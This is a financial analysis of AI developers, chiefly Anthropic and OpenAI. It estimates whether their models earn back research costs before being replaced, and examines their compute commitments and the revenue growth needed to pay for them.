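In the same comparison, Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's 2025 costs at $9.7 billion before the company's accounts were known. The actual figure was $12.65 billion. The estimate for compute, $6.8 billion, was close to the actual $7.33 billion. Most of the error was in other costs, probably because Epoch AI worked from a reported loss before interest, tax and depreciation, which startups usually calculate without counting pay in shares.

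### The critics' reading

Elson's case against the labs is that AI is "uninvestable" if it can't make more money than it spends. This is uncontroversial if it means that AI can never do so. But if the test applies to a single year, it would have ruled out investing in Amazon in every year before 2003, and in Larch, whose research has a positive net present value. Elson wrote before Anthropic's accounts came out, and thought that none of the labs had come close to a profit.

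Elson also estimated Anthropic's 2025 operating loss at $11 billion, a figure he called "highly theoretical". The actual loss was $8.06 billion. The Wall Street Journal had put Anthropic's compute costs at $7 billion, which was nearly right, but Elson raised this to $11 billion because he believed the Journal had greatly underestimated OpenAI's compute costs, at $17 billion. He seems to have compared the $17 billion with OpenAI's entire cost of revenue and research, including salaries. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft were $17.2 billion, close to the Journal's figure.

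His doubts about Anthropic's first profitable quarter were better founded. He argued that the profit depended on a temporary discount on computing from SpaceX, and that when the discount ended, the bill would rise to $15 billion a year, or $3.75 billion a quarter. Anthropic did make the profit, but its compute costs rose by $4.3 billion in the next quarter and it returned to an operating loss.

In *Exit Liquidity*, Zitron (2026) accuses Anthropic of misleading investors on a scale never before seen in a listing. He argues that the company that made a profit in the second quarter was "a completely different company" from the one now selling shares, which has over $430 billion of obligations it can't cancel. The economist Paul Kedrosky, whom he quotes, makes the milder point that Anthropic's accounts look as good now as they ever will, because the business is about to need far more capital.

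The third-quarter results, which came out five days after Zitron's article, support the milder version, since compute took a larger share of revenue and the adjusted margin shrank. They also weaken the accusation of deceit, because Anthropic published a loss-making quarter more than two weeks before it sold any shares, and its prospectus lists the obligations Zitron complains of. Mowshowitz had already argued that the quarter was missing from the first filing only because 26 days was too short to prepare accounts to the required standard.

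Zitron's other argument is that customers may eventually stop paying for AI if it doesn't make them richer. He quotes Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who finds that revenue per worker and profit margins have not risen at large American companies outside the biggest technology firms. In September, however, Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, according to Sacra. The two findings are compatible, because companies often pay for a new technology for years before it raises their profits, and some never recover the money.

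Mowshowitz replies to the critics that Anthropic is simply profitable, because it had positive cash flow and its enormous net loss came from notes that were effectively shares already. This is right about the net loss but too generous about the operating result. Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.3 billion over the first nine months of 2026, counting pay in shares and the donations as costs. The $2.4 billion of interest it earned on money raised from investors more than covered that loss.

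Neither reply works for OpenAI, because its operating loss for 2025 excludes the revaluations and it still had a loss after subtracting all its research spending. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) quotes the Journal's judgment in November that the company "remains far off from profitability".

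## Do AI models earn back their development cost before they are replaced?

The accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic list costs by year, not by model, so they alone can't show whether Amodei was right that each model makes money. To work out a model's payback multiple, m, an outsider has to decide which sales and which research belong to it. For a 20 percent annual return, investors need a multiple of 1.2 if the money takes a year to come back, but only about 1.06 if it takes four months.

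### GPT-5's four months

Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI made the most detailed attempt to answer this question. They published their analysis in January 2026 and revised it in March, raising their estimate of inference costs and lowering the one for marketing. Both versions predate OpenAI's accounts, which came out in June. The analysis covers the 127 days from August 7, 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, to December 11, when it released GPT-5.2. OpenAI doesn't report sales by model, so the analysis counts all its sales in that period, including those from older models.

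| August 7 to December 11, 2025 | $ billion | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 6.1 | Monthly sales of just over $1 billion in July and $1.7 billion in December, with steady growth in between |
| Inference compute | −4.3 | The year's reported inference costs, divided in proportion to revenue |
| Gross profit | 1.8 | |
| Staff who run the products | −1.2 | 40 percent of all pay, including shares |
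| Sales and marketing | −0.5 | Spending in 2024, scaled up with revenue |
| Administration | −0.2 | Spending in 2024, scaled up by 1.6 to 2 times |
| Result before research | −0.1 | |

Sevilla and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 and the products sold with it made a gross profit of about $2 billion, or 30 percent of revenue. When they reran the calculation with many combinations of plausible inputs, 90 percent of the resulting margins were between 25 and 45 percent. After subtracting the costs of staff, marketing and administration, but not research, the margin was about −5 percent, with a range from −30 to +10 percent.

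They estimated that OpenAI spent $15 billion on research in 2025, about $5 billion of it between the release of an earlier model, o3, in mid-April and the launch of GPT-5. Dividing the $2 billion that GPT-5 earned by this $5 billion gives an m of 0.4 (0.34 with unrounded figures, and 0.3 to 0.5 across the range for the gross margin). GPT-5 would have had to earn about three times as much to repay those four months of research.

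Some of their choices made OpenAI's results look better. They started counting development costs in April, although OpenAI had worked on GPT-5 for longer. They also left out Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, reportedly about 20 percent, because it splits the profit between two companies without changing the total. But it is a cost to OpenAI's shareholders, and subtracting it would leave about $0.6 billion of gross profit and an m of only 0.1.

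Stopping the count in December worked against OpenAI, since GPT-5.2 may have reused much of GPT-5. Counting the two as one generation adds about $2 billion of gross profit by early March 2026 and at least two more months of research, which raises the cost to over $7 billion. That makes m a little under 0.6. Sevilla and colleagues thought the combined generation might break even with three more months of sales. At about $0.7 billion of gross profit a month, it would need more than four months even if research cost only $7 billion, which was their minimum.

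Epoch AI has commercial relationships with several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and says these companies did not review the analysis. A wish to please them would have pushed m up, but Sevilla and colleagues still concluded that GPT-5 had not paid for itself. They didn't consider it a bad investment, because a model that loses money can still attract customers and investors for the next one.

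### Checking the study against the accounts

OpenAI's audited accounts, which Zitron published in 2026, show a gross margin of 28 percent for 2024 and 43 percent for 2025. They rule out the gloomier view he took in 2025 in *Why Everybody Is Losing Money On AI*, that developers lost money just by running their models, before any spending on research. He had put OpenAI's 2024 margin at 10 percent.

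Sevilla and colleagues underestimated both OpenAI's research costs, which were $19.2 billion in 2025 rather than $15 billion, and its gross margin, which was about ten points higher than they thought. The audited figures for the same two periods give a gross profit of $2.6 billion and research costs of $6.7 billion, so m is 0.39, close to their estimate because the two errors almost cancel out.

A rougher check compares whole years. OpenAI's gross profit in 2025 was $5.57 billion, or 0.71 times the $7.81 billion it spent on research in 2024. This is much higher than 0.4, but both ratios are for the same business. Research spending grew about 2.5-fold in a year, so the same gross profit covers a larger share of research spending from longer ago. The table uses OpenAI's 2025 gross profit throughout and changes only the assumed time between research and sales. The last row also assumes that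 research spending grew just as fast before 2024.

| Gap between the research and the sales | OpenAI's m | m needed for a 20 percent annual return |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 1.0 |
| Four months | 0.39 | 1.06 |
| One year | 0.71 | 1.2 |
| Two years | 1.75 | 1.44 |

OpenAI's research would have repaid its investors if the average research dollar had been spent about 21 months before the sales it led to. That is a long gap for this industry, because when spending grows 2.5-fold a year, most of the cost of any long project comes near the end. If GPT-5 had taken two years, the average dollar would have been spent about nine months before the launch. The average sale came two months after launch, so the gap would have been 11 months, which gives an m of roughly 0.65.

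OpenAI doesn't seem to be earning back a larger share of its research spending in 2026. Its revenue for the first nine months was $22.4 billion, and October's pace would bring the year to about $35 billion. If the gross margin stays at its first-quarter level of 39 percent, gross profit will be about $13.6 billion, which is again 71 percent of the previous year's research spending.

Free users explain much of the shortfall. Sevilla and colleagues cite reporting by The Information that OpenAI spent more than $8 billion on inference in 2025, of which only about $4.5 billion went to serving paying customers. If OpenAI had served only those customers, its gross profit would have been about $8.6 billion and the year-on-year m about 1.1. But many paying customers started as free users, so OpenAI could not have dropped the free service and kept all its sales.

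### Anthropic

Anthropic reports one figure for all its compute, so estimating its m takes more guesswork. According to Sacra, its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion and its compute cost was $18.8 billion, which leaves $14.4 billion. Getting from this to gross profit means adding back the compute used for research and subtracting the share that cloud companies keep of what their customers pay for Claude. If they keep a fifth, that comes to about $3 billion over the nine months.

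Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025. After subtracting the cloud companies' share, the $14.4 billion is still nearly three times that. But the $4.1 billion leaves out researchers' pay, and nobody outside the company knows how much that was. The harshest assumption is that everything Anthropic spent in 2025 was research, a total of $12.65 billion including salespeople and compute for serving customers. Even then, m will be above 1.4 if October's sales pace lasts until December, because about $18 billion of 2026 revenue will remain after all compute and the cloud companies' share.

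A one-year gap also makes Anthropic look better because its costs are growing so fast. If 60 percent of its compute goes to research, as Epoch AI's 2025 figures imply, and half of its other costs do too, its gross profit in the third quarter of 2026 is about $11.6 billion and its research spending in the second is about $5.9 billion. With this one-quarter gap, m is about 2. It is still about 2 if only 40 percent of compute goes to research, because moving a dollar of compute from serving customers to research raises both gross profit and research spending. The assumption about other costs matters more. If they were all research, m would be 1.4, and if none were, it would be 3.5.

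| Research | Gross profit compared with it | m |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April–August 2025 | August–December 2025 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 2025 | 0.71 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 2026, projected | about 0.7 |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 2025 | roughly 0.5 to 0.8 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 2026, projected | at least 1.4 |
| Anthropic, April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 | about 2 |

Anthropic's recent research spending supports the labs' claim that models earn back their development cost, but OpenAI's doesn't. The claim was probably not yet true of Anthropic when Amodei gave his "cartoonish" example in August 2025. At the 40 percent margin that The Information reported, Anthropic made a gross profit of about $1.8 billion in 2025, about half of what it had spent in 2024 ($2.4 billion on compute and about $1 billion on everything else). The multiple later rose because revenue grew rapidly. Tully notes that Anthropic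 earned $0.69 for each dollar of compute in the last quarter of 2025 and $2.08 two quarters later. By the third quarter of 2026 it had fallen to $1.72.

An m of about 2 also explains how Anthropic can be close to breaking even while it expands. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, its spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year, so the cost growth factor, g, is about 1.4 per quarter. Each quarter's gross profit covers that growth and leaves some money for sales and administration.

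Smaller developers are much further from covering their costs. In 2025, MiniMax and Z.ai each had enough revenue left after paying for inference to cover about a tenth of their research compute costs. The same calculation for OpenAI, using what it paid Microsoft for research, gives about half.

### Which research belongs to which model?

A lab can make almost any model look profitable by choosing which costs to count. Epoch AI has estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work, with only a minority going to the final training of the models it released. If a fifth of the $5 billion spent before GPT-5 went to its final training, counting only that fifth raises m from 0.4 to 2, meaning the model earned twice what its final training cost.

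Investors should use the larger cost, which includes experiments and researchers' pay. Nobody could have trained GPT-5 without the experiments, and a lab can't tell in advance which of them will fail, so it has to pay for the failures too, as a drug company pays for compounds that don't work. When the head of a lab says that a model has paid for itself, the claim means little until the lab says whether the cost includes experiments and researchers' pay.

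Some of the research charged to GPT-5 will also help later models, but GPT-5 benefited from research that OpenAI did for earlier ones, such as o1. Suppose 30 percent of each generation's research serves the next. Then $1.5 billion of GPT-5's $5 billion cost moves to the next generation, and 30 percent of the previous generation's cost moves to GPT-5. Given OpenAI's rate of growth, the previous generation's research cost about $3.7 billion, so this adds $1.1 billion. GPT-5's cost falls to $4.6 billion, and m rises from 0.4 to 0.43.

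Moving research costs between generations changes the result little, because each model passes some costs to its successor and takes on some from its predecessor. The result would change much more if the research stayed useful for several years, as Zhang and colleagues believe some of a developer's know-how does. OpenAI's early work on reasoning may be an example. But then sales in 2025 would also have to repay research from 2023 and earlier, which the year-on-year calculation leaves out.

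### What ends a model's earning life

At $0.4 billion of gross profit a month, GPT-5 would have needed about a year to repay the $5 billion. Google's Gemini 3 Pro arguably overtook it within three months, and OpenAI replaced it after four.

Losing the lead didn't reduce OpenAI's sales, however. According to Sevilla and colleagues, revenue averaged about $1.5 billion a month while GPT-5 was the main model, and reached $1.7 billion in December and $2.1 billion in February. Most ChatGPT users stayed and moved to the next version. A model's customers can therefore keep paying the lab long after that model is replaced, provided the lab keeps releasing new ones.

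Anthropic had a similar experience in 2026. Mowshowitz links its slower growth in the third quarter to users disliking several of its Opus models and being impressed by OpenAI's Astra, though some people also blame the summer. Sacra reports that companies often use both labs' models and shift work between them as new releases change which model is best for a task. A lab that falls behind in a market growing this fast grows more slowly, but the same loss of share would reduce its revenue if the market stopped growing.

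Open models limit how long a lab can charge extra for being ahead. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated on December 3 that the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best public closed models. In October, Epoch AI measured a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. Three months is less time than GPT-5 spent as OpenAI's main model, and a quarter of the time GPT-5 needed to earn back its research cost.

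So far the open models have taken little of the revenue from AI. China's six leading AI companies, which include the makers of the strongest open models, earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, according to Epoch AI. But open models give large customers an alternative. Cursor, a coding tool that Zitron described in 2025 as Anthropic's largest customer, has since built its own model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. American companies such as Fireworks run Kimi K3 on servers in the United States and don't keep customers' data, which removes a common objection to using a Chinese model.

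Competition also lowers prices. Price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, as Nolan reported. That was about 5 percent of its second-quarter revenue, but usage rose so much that revenue still grew by $5.4 billion. A price cut reduces gross profit by a larger percentage than it reduces revenue, because running the model costs the same as before. If a lab charges $100 for something that costs it $50 and cuts the price by 5 percent, its gross profit falls by 10 percent, and m falls with it. Cheaper inference can offset this, and lower prices also bring in work that customers would not have paid for before.

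Whether a model earns back its development cost depends largely on how easily customers can leave. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave whenever they like. The figures in the prospectus support this. In the first nine months of 2026, about 79 percent of revenue came from customers who pay for what they use, and 21 percent from subscriptions. At the end of September, contracts guaranteed only $13.8 billion of future revenue, less than the company's revenue in the previous three months. The five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue. According to Sacra, the legal software company Spellbook moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic released a competing product.

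Other figures suggest that few customers want to leave. Besides the ninefold rise in existing customers' spending, the number of customers paying Anthropic over $100,000 a year has risen from 950 to more than 11,900. But in the year these figures cover, nearly everyone was using more AI and Anthropic released several new models, so we can't tell from them how many customers would stay with a lab whose models had stopped improving.

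AI may also shorten models' lives by speeding up research. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes a warning from the amended prospectus that the company "may imminently meet" its own definition of AI dramatically accelerating progress. If AI makes research cheaper, each model costs less to develop and m rises. If rivals speed up as well, each model also has less time to earn. A lab gains only if its costs fall faster than its models' lives shorten, or if it speeds up its research well before the others.

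### Could one lab stop research and live off its models?

Altman's remark that OpenAI would be very profitable without training suggests that a lab whose investors lost patience could stop developing models and collect the profit on those it has. Patel objected that the profit would last about two months. How much the lab could still earn depends heavily on how long customers stay. If revenue halves at regular intervals after research stops, the lab's total future revenue is its current yearly revenue multiplied by the halving time in years and divided by 0.69. The last column uses Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which comes to $68 billion a year.

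| Time for revenue to halve | Total future revenue, in months of current sales | Total for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks | 4 | $23 billion |
| 6 months | 9 | $49 billion |
| 1 year | 17 | $98 billion |
| 2 years | 35 | $196 billion |

The 12-week figure comes from OpenRouter, where a leading model loses half its share of revenue in that time. Most businesses would take longer to leave, because they have connected Claude to their files and trained their staff to use it. But even a halving time of two years gives $196 billion of revenue, before subtracting the cost of running the models. Investors valued Anthropic at $1.7 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, so nearly all of that value depends on models it hasn't developed yet.

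OpenAI is in a weaker position to try this. It would have lost $1.7 billion in 2025 even without research, so it would have had to cut marketing or the free service too, and either cut could have driven customers away faster. Anthropic doesn't present stopping as an option. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, its core plan is to use AI to improve its own AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

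### Could the whole industry stop?

In online debates about AI's finances, some people argue that the rapid replacement of models is a problem for each lab but not for the industry. A lab that stops research loses customers to competitors with better models. If every lab ran out of money for research, no better models would come out, and the existing ones would keep selling for years. Those sales would eventually pay for new models at a slower pace, and each new model would have longer to earn back its cost.

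The argument that AI models would repay their research costs if all companies stopped developing new ones is sound but limited. GPT-5 needed about a year of sales to repay its research but was replaced after four months, and a halt would have given it the full year. Running the models earns more than it costs, so a funding crisis would probably not make AI disappear.

But a halt in funding would affect some labs before others. In the third quarter of 2026 OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and adjusted costs of about $21 billion, so without new money it would have had to cut its spending by about half. Anthropic made a small adjusted profit even after research costs and could have continued at the same scale. In a funding shortage, customers would therefore move to the labs that depend least on new money.

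If all the labs stopped spending on research, each would also be tempted to start again. Suppose four labs each earn a gross profit of $10 billion a year and spend $8 billion of it on research. If all four stop, each keeps $10 billion. If only one continues and its better model wins half of the others' customers, its gross profit rises to $25 billion and it keeps $17 billion after research, while the others keep $5 billion each.

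Prices would also probably fall if the leading labs stopped developing new models. Open models are about three months behind, so they would soon catch up unless their developers ran out of money too. Several companies would then be selling similar models, and some of them, like Fireworks, have no research to pay for. Customers would still have AI, perhaps at lower prices, but the labs' investors might never recover the development costs.

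The argument is weakest for Google, which funds its AI research mainly from advertising and doesn't need its models to earn back their cost on any schedule. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI may have had slightly more compute than Google DeepMind at the end of 2025, but the ranges overlap. DeepMind had the equivalent of between 1 million and 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and OpenAI had about 1.7 million. Google also designs its own chips and can put its Gemini models into Search, Android and Chrome, where they reach people who never chose an AI provider.

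As of June, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. After that, they would have to use savings or borrow, and their shareholders could object. Still, OpenAI's whole research budget for 2025 was only about 2 percent of annual AI capital spending, which Epoch AI says is approaching $1 trillion. Google could cut its building program heavily and still pay for research on that scale.

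If OpenAI and Anthropic stopped their research, research would also become cheaper for others, because cloud companies would have idle machines to rent out. Most of the world's AI compute is already outside the leading labs, according to Epoch AI.

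## What happens if an AI lab's revenue grows more slowly than the computing it has ordered?

A lab that stopped its research tomorrow would still have to pay for most of the computing it had already ordered. Suppliers need a year or two to build a data center, so labs sign contracts for capacity long before they know how many customers will use it.

Amodei gave Patel an extreme example in February 2026. Anthropic's revenue was about $10 billion a year and had been growing about tenfold annually. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, and Anthropic could have ordered $1 trillion a year of computing to match. But if revenue grew only fivefold a year, it would reach $250 billion, a quarter of the computing bill. Amodei said even $800 billion in revenue would leave the company bankrupt.

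### When demand differs from the forecast

Amodei concluded that a lab profits when it underestimates demand and loses money when it overestimates it. The table shows whether this holds for his hypothetical lab, which buys $100 billion of compute, plans to keep half of it for research and expects $150 billion in revenue.

| $ billion | Demand 50% below forecast | As forecast | Demand 50% above forecast |
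|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 75 | 150 | 225 |
| Compute bill | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| Compute used for customers | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| Compute left for research | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| Profit or loss | −25 | +50 | +125 |

The compute bill is the same in every column, so any change in revenue changes profit by the same amount. When demand is weak, the lab loses money and does more research than it planned, while strong demand brings a large profit but leaves little compute for research.

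With a gross margin of two-thirds, this lab breaks even if revenue falls a third short of the forecast. With a margin of 50 percent, it would expect only $100 billion in revenue from the same capacity. It would then break even if the forecast was right and lose $50 billion if demand was half the forecast. Amodei therefore describes high margins as a buffer against ordering too much computing.

His rule fits Anthropic better than OpenAI, which planned to make losses. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI expects revenue of about $35 billion this year. If its gross margin has stayed at 39 percent, serving customers costs about $21 billion, which leaves at least $29 billion, or 57 percent of its compute spending, for research. That share is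 well above its gross margin, so OpenAI would have lost money even if it had forecast its revenue perfectly.

### Buying capacity at short notice

A lab with more customers than it expected can keep its research at the planned level by buying extra capacity at short notice, usually at a higher price. In the right-hand column of the table, the lab would need another $25 billion worth of compute to do this. If short-term capacity costs twice as much, it pays $50 billion, and its profit falls from $125 billion to $75 billion. The lab with a 50 percent margin would gain nothing from the unexpected customers, because they would bring in $50 billion and the extra compute would cost $50 billion.

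Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026. According to Nolan, it told investors only that this capacity "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its long contracts. If it cost twice as much, the same machines would have cost $2.5 billion under long contracts, and the quarter's $0.6 billion operating loss would have been a $1.9 billion profit. So a lab that underestimates demand can still report a loss if it pays enough for extra compute to keep its customers and continue its research.

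How much compute a lab should order in advance depends on how much more it costs at short notice than under a long contract. Suppose a unit costs $1 under a long contract and $2 at short notice. A lab that orders early pays $1 whether or not customers come, while a lab that waits pays $2 only if they do. Ordering early is cheaper on average if the chance of needing the unit is above 50 percent. If the short-notice price is only $1.25, that chance has to be above 80 percent.

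In December 2025 Amodei said that Anthropic planned around growth near the 10th percentile, a forecast it had about a 90 percent chance of beating (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). By the price rule alone, planning this cautiously makes sense only if short-term capacity costs about 11 percent more than capacity ordered in advance. But the rule leaves out bankruptcy, which costs far more than an expensive quarter, so a company that can't survive overestimating its growth should order less than the rule suggests.

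Altman took the opposite view in November 2025, writing that having too little compute was a bigger and more likely risk for OpenAI than having too much. A year later, his warning seems to fit Anthropic better, because it ran short of compute and paid extra. OpenAI's revenue has fallen behind its plan, so it now seems more at risk of having too much.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's prospectus, updated on November 2, lists $895.4 billion of future payments, mostly for computing. The schedule below uses figures from Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026).

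| Period | Payments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $69.8 billion | $70 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $377.7 billion | $116 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $447.9 billion | $30 billion |

Another version of the prospectus, filed eight days later, raised the total to $900.9 billion and the first year's payments to $70.7 billion. Neither total includes the $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements that don't set a fixed price.

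About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion comes from contracts that somebody can still terminate or that depend on unmet conditions, such as a supplier finding the money to build. The other $681.6 billion, or 76 percent, is firm, and in the first year 94 percent is firm. Anthropic owes at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity. However, it pays only as they deliver it (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

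The firm share may be a little lower than this. In July Cape Fear Advisors found a contract in SpaceX's accounts under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side can cancel it with 90 days' notice. That is $15 billion a year, but contracts classed as conditional or terminable account for only $4.3 billion of Anthropic's first-year payments. Either the terms have changed since July or Anthropic classifies the contract differently. Anthropic has since agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX through 2029, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

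Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion is equivalent to $68 billion a year, slightly less than the payments due in the next 12 months. The company also had $146.6 billion of liquidity at the end of September, enough to cover about two years of payments at the first year's level. That liquidity includes a credit line, and Anthropic would have to repay anything it borrowed.

The company has $13.8 billion of future revenue under contract, about 2% of what it has firmly promised to pay suppliers. Kahn reports that it now offers business customers lower prices if they sign multi-year contracts that they can't cancel and that require a minimum spend.

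### Which growth paths cover the payments?

The next table compares Anthropic's payments up to the end of 2030 with what its revenue would leave to pay them, under these assumptions:

- Revenue starts from the third quarter's pace of $68 billion a year.
- Costs other than computing take 30 cents of each dollar of revenue. In the third quarter they took about 27 cents, leaving out pay in shares and the donation charge.
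- Payments between October 2027 and December 2030 are spread evenly, and Anthropic orders nothing more.
- Reserves are $264 billion. This is the September liquidity plus the $91.6 billion that Anthropic received from its listing and $26 billion from a private share sale, both reported in Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026).

| Revenue path | Revenue in the year to September 2030 | Available for computing by the end of 2030 | Surplus or shortfall against $447.5 billion | Reserves left |
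|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves at once and stays there | $34 billion | $101 billion | −$346 billion | None from early 2030 |
| Stays at today's pace | $68 billion | $202 billion | −$245 billion | $19 billion |
| Grows 25% a year | $166 billion | $379 billion | −$68 billion | $196 billion |
| Doubles at once, then stops growing | $136 billion | $405 billion | −$43 billion | $221 billion |
| Grows 50% a year | $344 billion | $670 billion | +$223 billion | $487 billion |

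Anthropic's revenue can cover its computing payments by itself if it grows about 32 percent a year, or 39 percent if other costs take 40 cents of each dollar. It grew more than that in the third quarter alone. Even with no growth, Anthropic would have just enough money to pay its bills until 2030, because investors have given it so much. Counting only the orders already placed, the chance of it running out of cash in the next three years looks small.

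The table makes the weak-revenue cases look better than they would be. A company whose revenue had halved would struggle to halve its spending on salaries and offices as quickly. If the $150 billion to $175 billion of payments without a fixed price all came due by 2030, they would use up all the reserves in the no-growth case and most of them in the 25 percent case.

The least realistic assumption is that Anthropic orders nothing more. Suppose its revenue doubles in the coming year and, in response, it orders another $100 billion a year of computing starting in October 2027. Its yearly payments would then be $216 billion. If revenue then stopped growing, Anthropic would have about $95 billion a year for computing, and the shortfall of $121 billion a year would use up its reserves in about two and a half years. A lab that orders more whenever it grows is most vulnerable to a slowdown just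 after its best years, when its newest orders are also its largest.

### OpenAI's changing plans

OpenAI has relied on future growth much more heavily. In the summer of 2025, it showed investors a plan to become profitable by 2030, with an operating loss of about $74 billion in 2028, roughly three-quarters of that year's revenue. Smith (2025), in *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028*, adds that the plan predated OpenAI's latest computing deals. The company has changed its figures several times since.

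| Forecast | Cash OpenAI expected to use up | Revenue in 2030 | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported in November 2025 | $115 billion through 2029 | about $200 billion | $1.4 trillion of commitments over eight years |
| February 2026 | $25 billion in 2026 | over $280 billion | about $600 billion by 2030 |
| May 2026 | $305 billion in 2026–2030 | – | – |
| July 2026 | $278 billion in 2026–2030 | $350 billion | $856 billion in 2026–2030 |
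| December 2026 | $45 billion in 2026, $40 billion in 2027 | – | $750 billion of commitments through 2030 |

The computing figures aren't fully comparable, because some cover only compute and others include infrastructure. Stan (2026) explains in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that OpenAI's planned spending on computing can rise while its expected cash burn falls, because its partners pay for much of the construction.

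OpenAI raised its revenue forecast for 2030 by 75 percent in less than a year, but not its forecast for 2026, which was about $36 billion in July and about $35 billion in December. Its cash burn is also far higher than in its 2025 plan, which was to burn 57 cents per dollar of revenue in both 2026 and 2027. According to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), spending accelerated sharply in the second half of the year. Burning $45 billion on $35 billion of revenue would be $1.29 per dollar.

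The forecast for 2027 depends on revenue tripling to $105 billion. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below what it had expected. To bring in $105 billion in 2027, it would have to grow about 11 percent every month and reach an annual rate of around $175 billion by December.

OpenAI's forecast implies that it will spend $145 billion in cash next year. If its revenue only doubled to $70 billion and its spending didn't change, it would burn $75 billion instead of $40 billion. If revenue stayed at the present rate, it would burn $95 billion. OpenAI told the Journal that it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, so it could survive one such year but probably not two without new money.

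OpenAI is already finding it harder to raise money. It has cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and the valuation it wants from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, and the round still hasn't closed. It has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). To get through 2030 under the July plan, it needs more than $100 billion beyond what it already has.

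### Can a lab still choose to stop losing money?

Defenders of the labs' losses often describe them as a choice. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company could break even if it wanted to. Whether it could depends on how much of its spending it can still cancel.

Larch can end its $20 million loss by cutting research from $60 million to $40 million. But suppose $40 million of the research budget is rent on a laboratory lease that lasts several more years, and the other $20 million is researchers' pay. To save $20 million, Larch would have to dismiss all its researchers and still pay for an empty laboratory. Larch chose the loss when it signed the lease, but cutting enough spending to end it now would stop all of the company's research.

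OpenAI is in a similar position this year. Its compute costs about $15 billion more than its revenue, so it would lose money even if it spent nothing on salaries or marketing. To break even, it would also have to cut some of its computing. OpenAI hasn't published the terms of its contracts, so outsiders can't tell how much computing it could cancel.

Anthropic had more freedom to cut costs in the third quarter, because half of its compute bill was for short-term capacity that it could soon stop buying. It now plans to replace this with cheaper long-term capacity, which will increase its profit if demand holds up but make its costs harder to cut if demand falls.

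A lab with too much capacity could rent it to someone else. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, rents a whole data center to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. That worked because Anthropic was short of compute at the time. In May, Epoch AI estimated that rental prices for AI chips had risen about 30 percent this year. Around the start of December, however, The Information reported unsold servers and falling rental rates. If customers lose interest in AI generally, many companies will try to rent out spare machines at once, and none will get much for them.

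Suppliers may also agree to delay or reduce a contract, since a bankrupt lab would pay them even less and some of them own shares in the lab. But a lab can't count on such a change when it places the order, and it would have to ask for one when investors were least willing to help.

### Why revenue might keep growing fast

Demand for AI has sometimes risen very fast. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly approaching $45 billion by May. Epoch AI thought this revenue almost certainly couldn't keep tripling every quarter.

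Anthropic has grown faster than it expected. Early this year it forecast revenue of up to $18 billion for 2026 and $55 billion for 2027, and did not expect positive cash flow until 2028, according to The Information. Its revenue was $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and its operations are already producing cash.

Anthropic's forecasts have been too low, which is a reason to expect fast growth in the industry. But OpenAI's sales have just stopped growing, so Anthropic's record doesn't make it likely that OpenAI will triple its revenue next year.

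Amodei expects much more money to come from automating work, and told Patel he found it hard to imagine AI companies not earning trillions of dollars a year before 2030. Patel put the world's wages at about $50 trillion a year. One percent of that is $500 billion, about as much as the $350 billion OpenAI wants in 2030 plus the $166 billion a year Anthropic needs to cover its average payments from late 2027, so both labs could pay their bills without companies replacing many workers.

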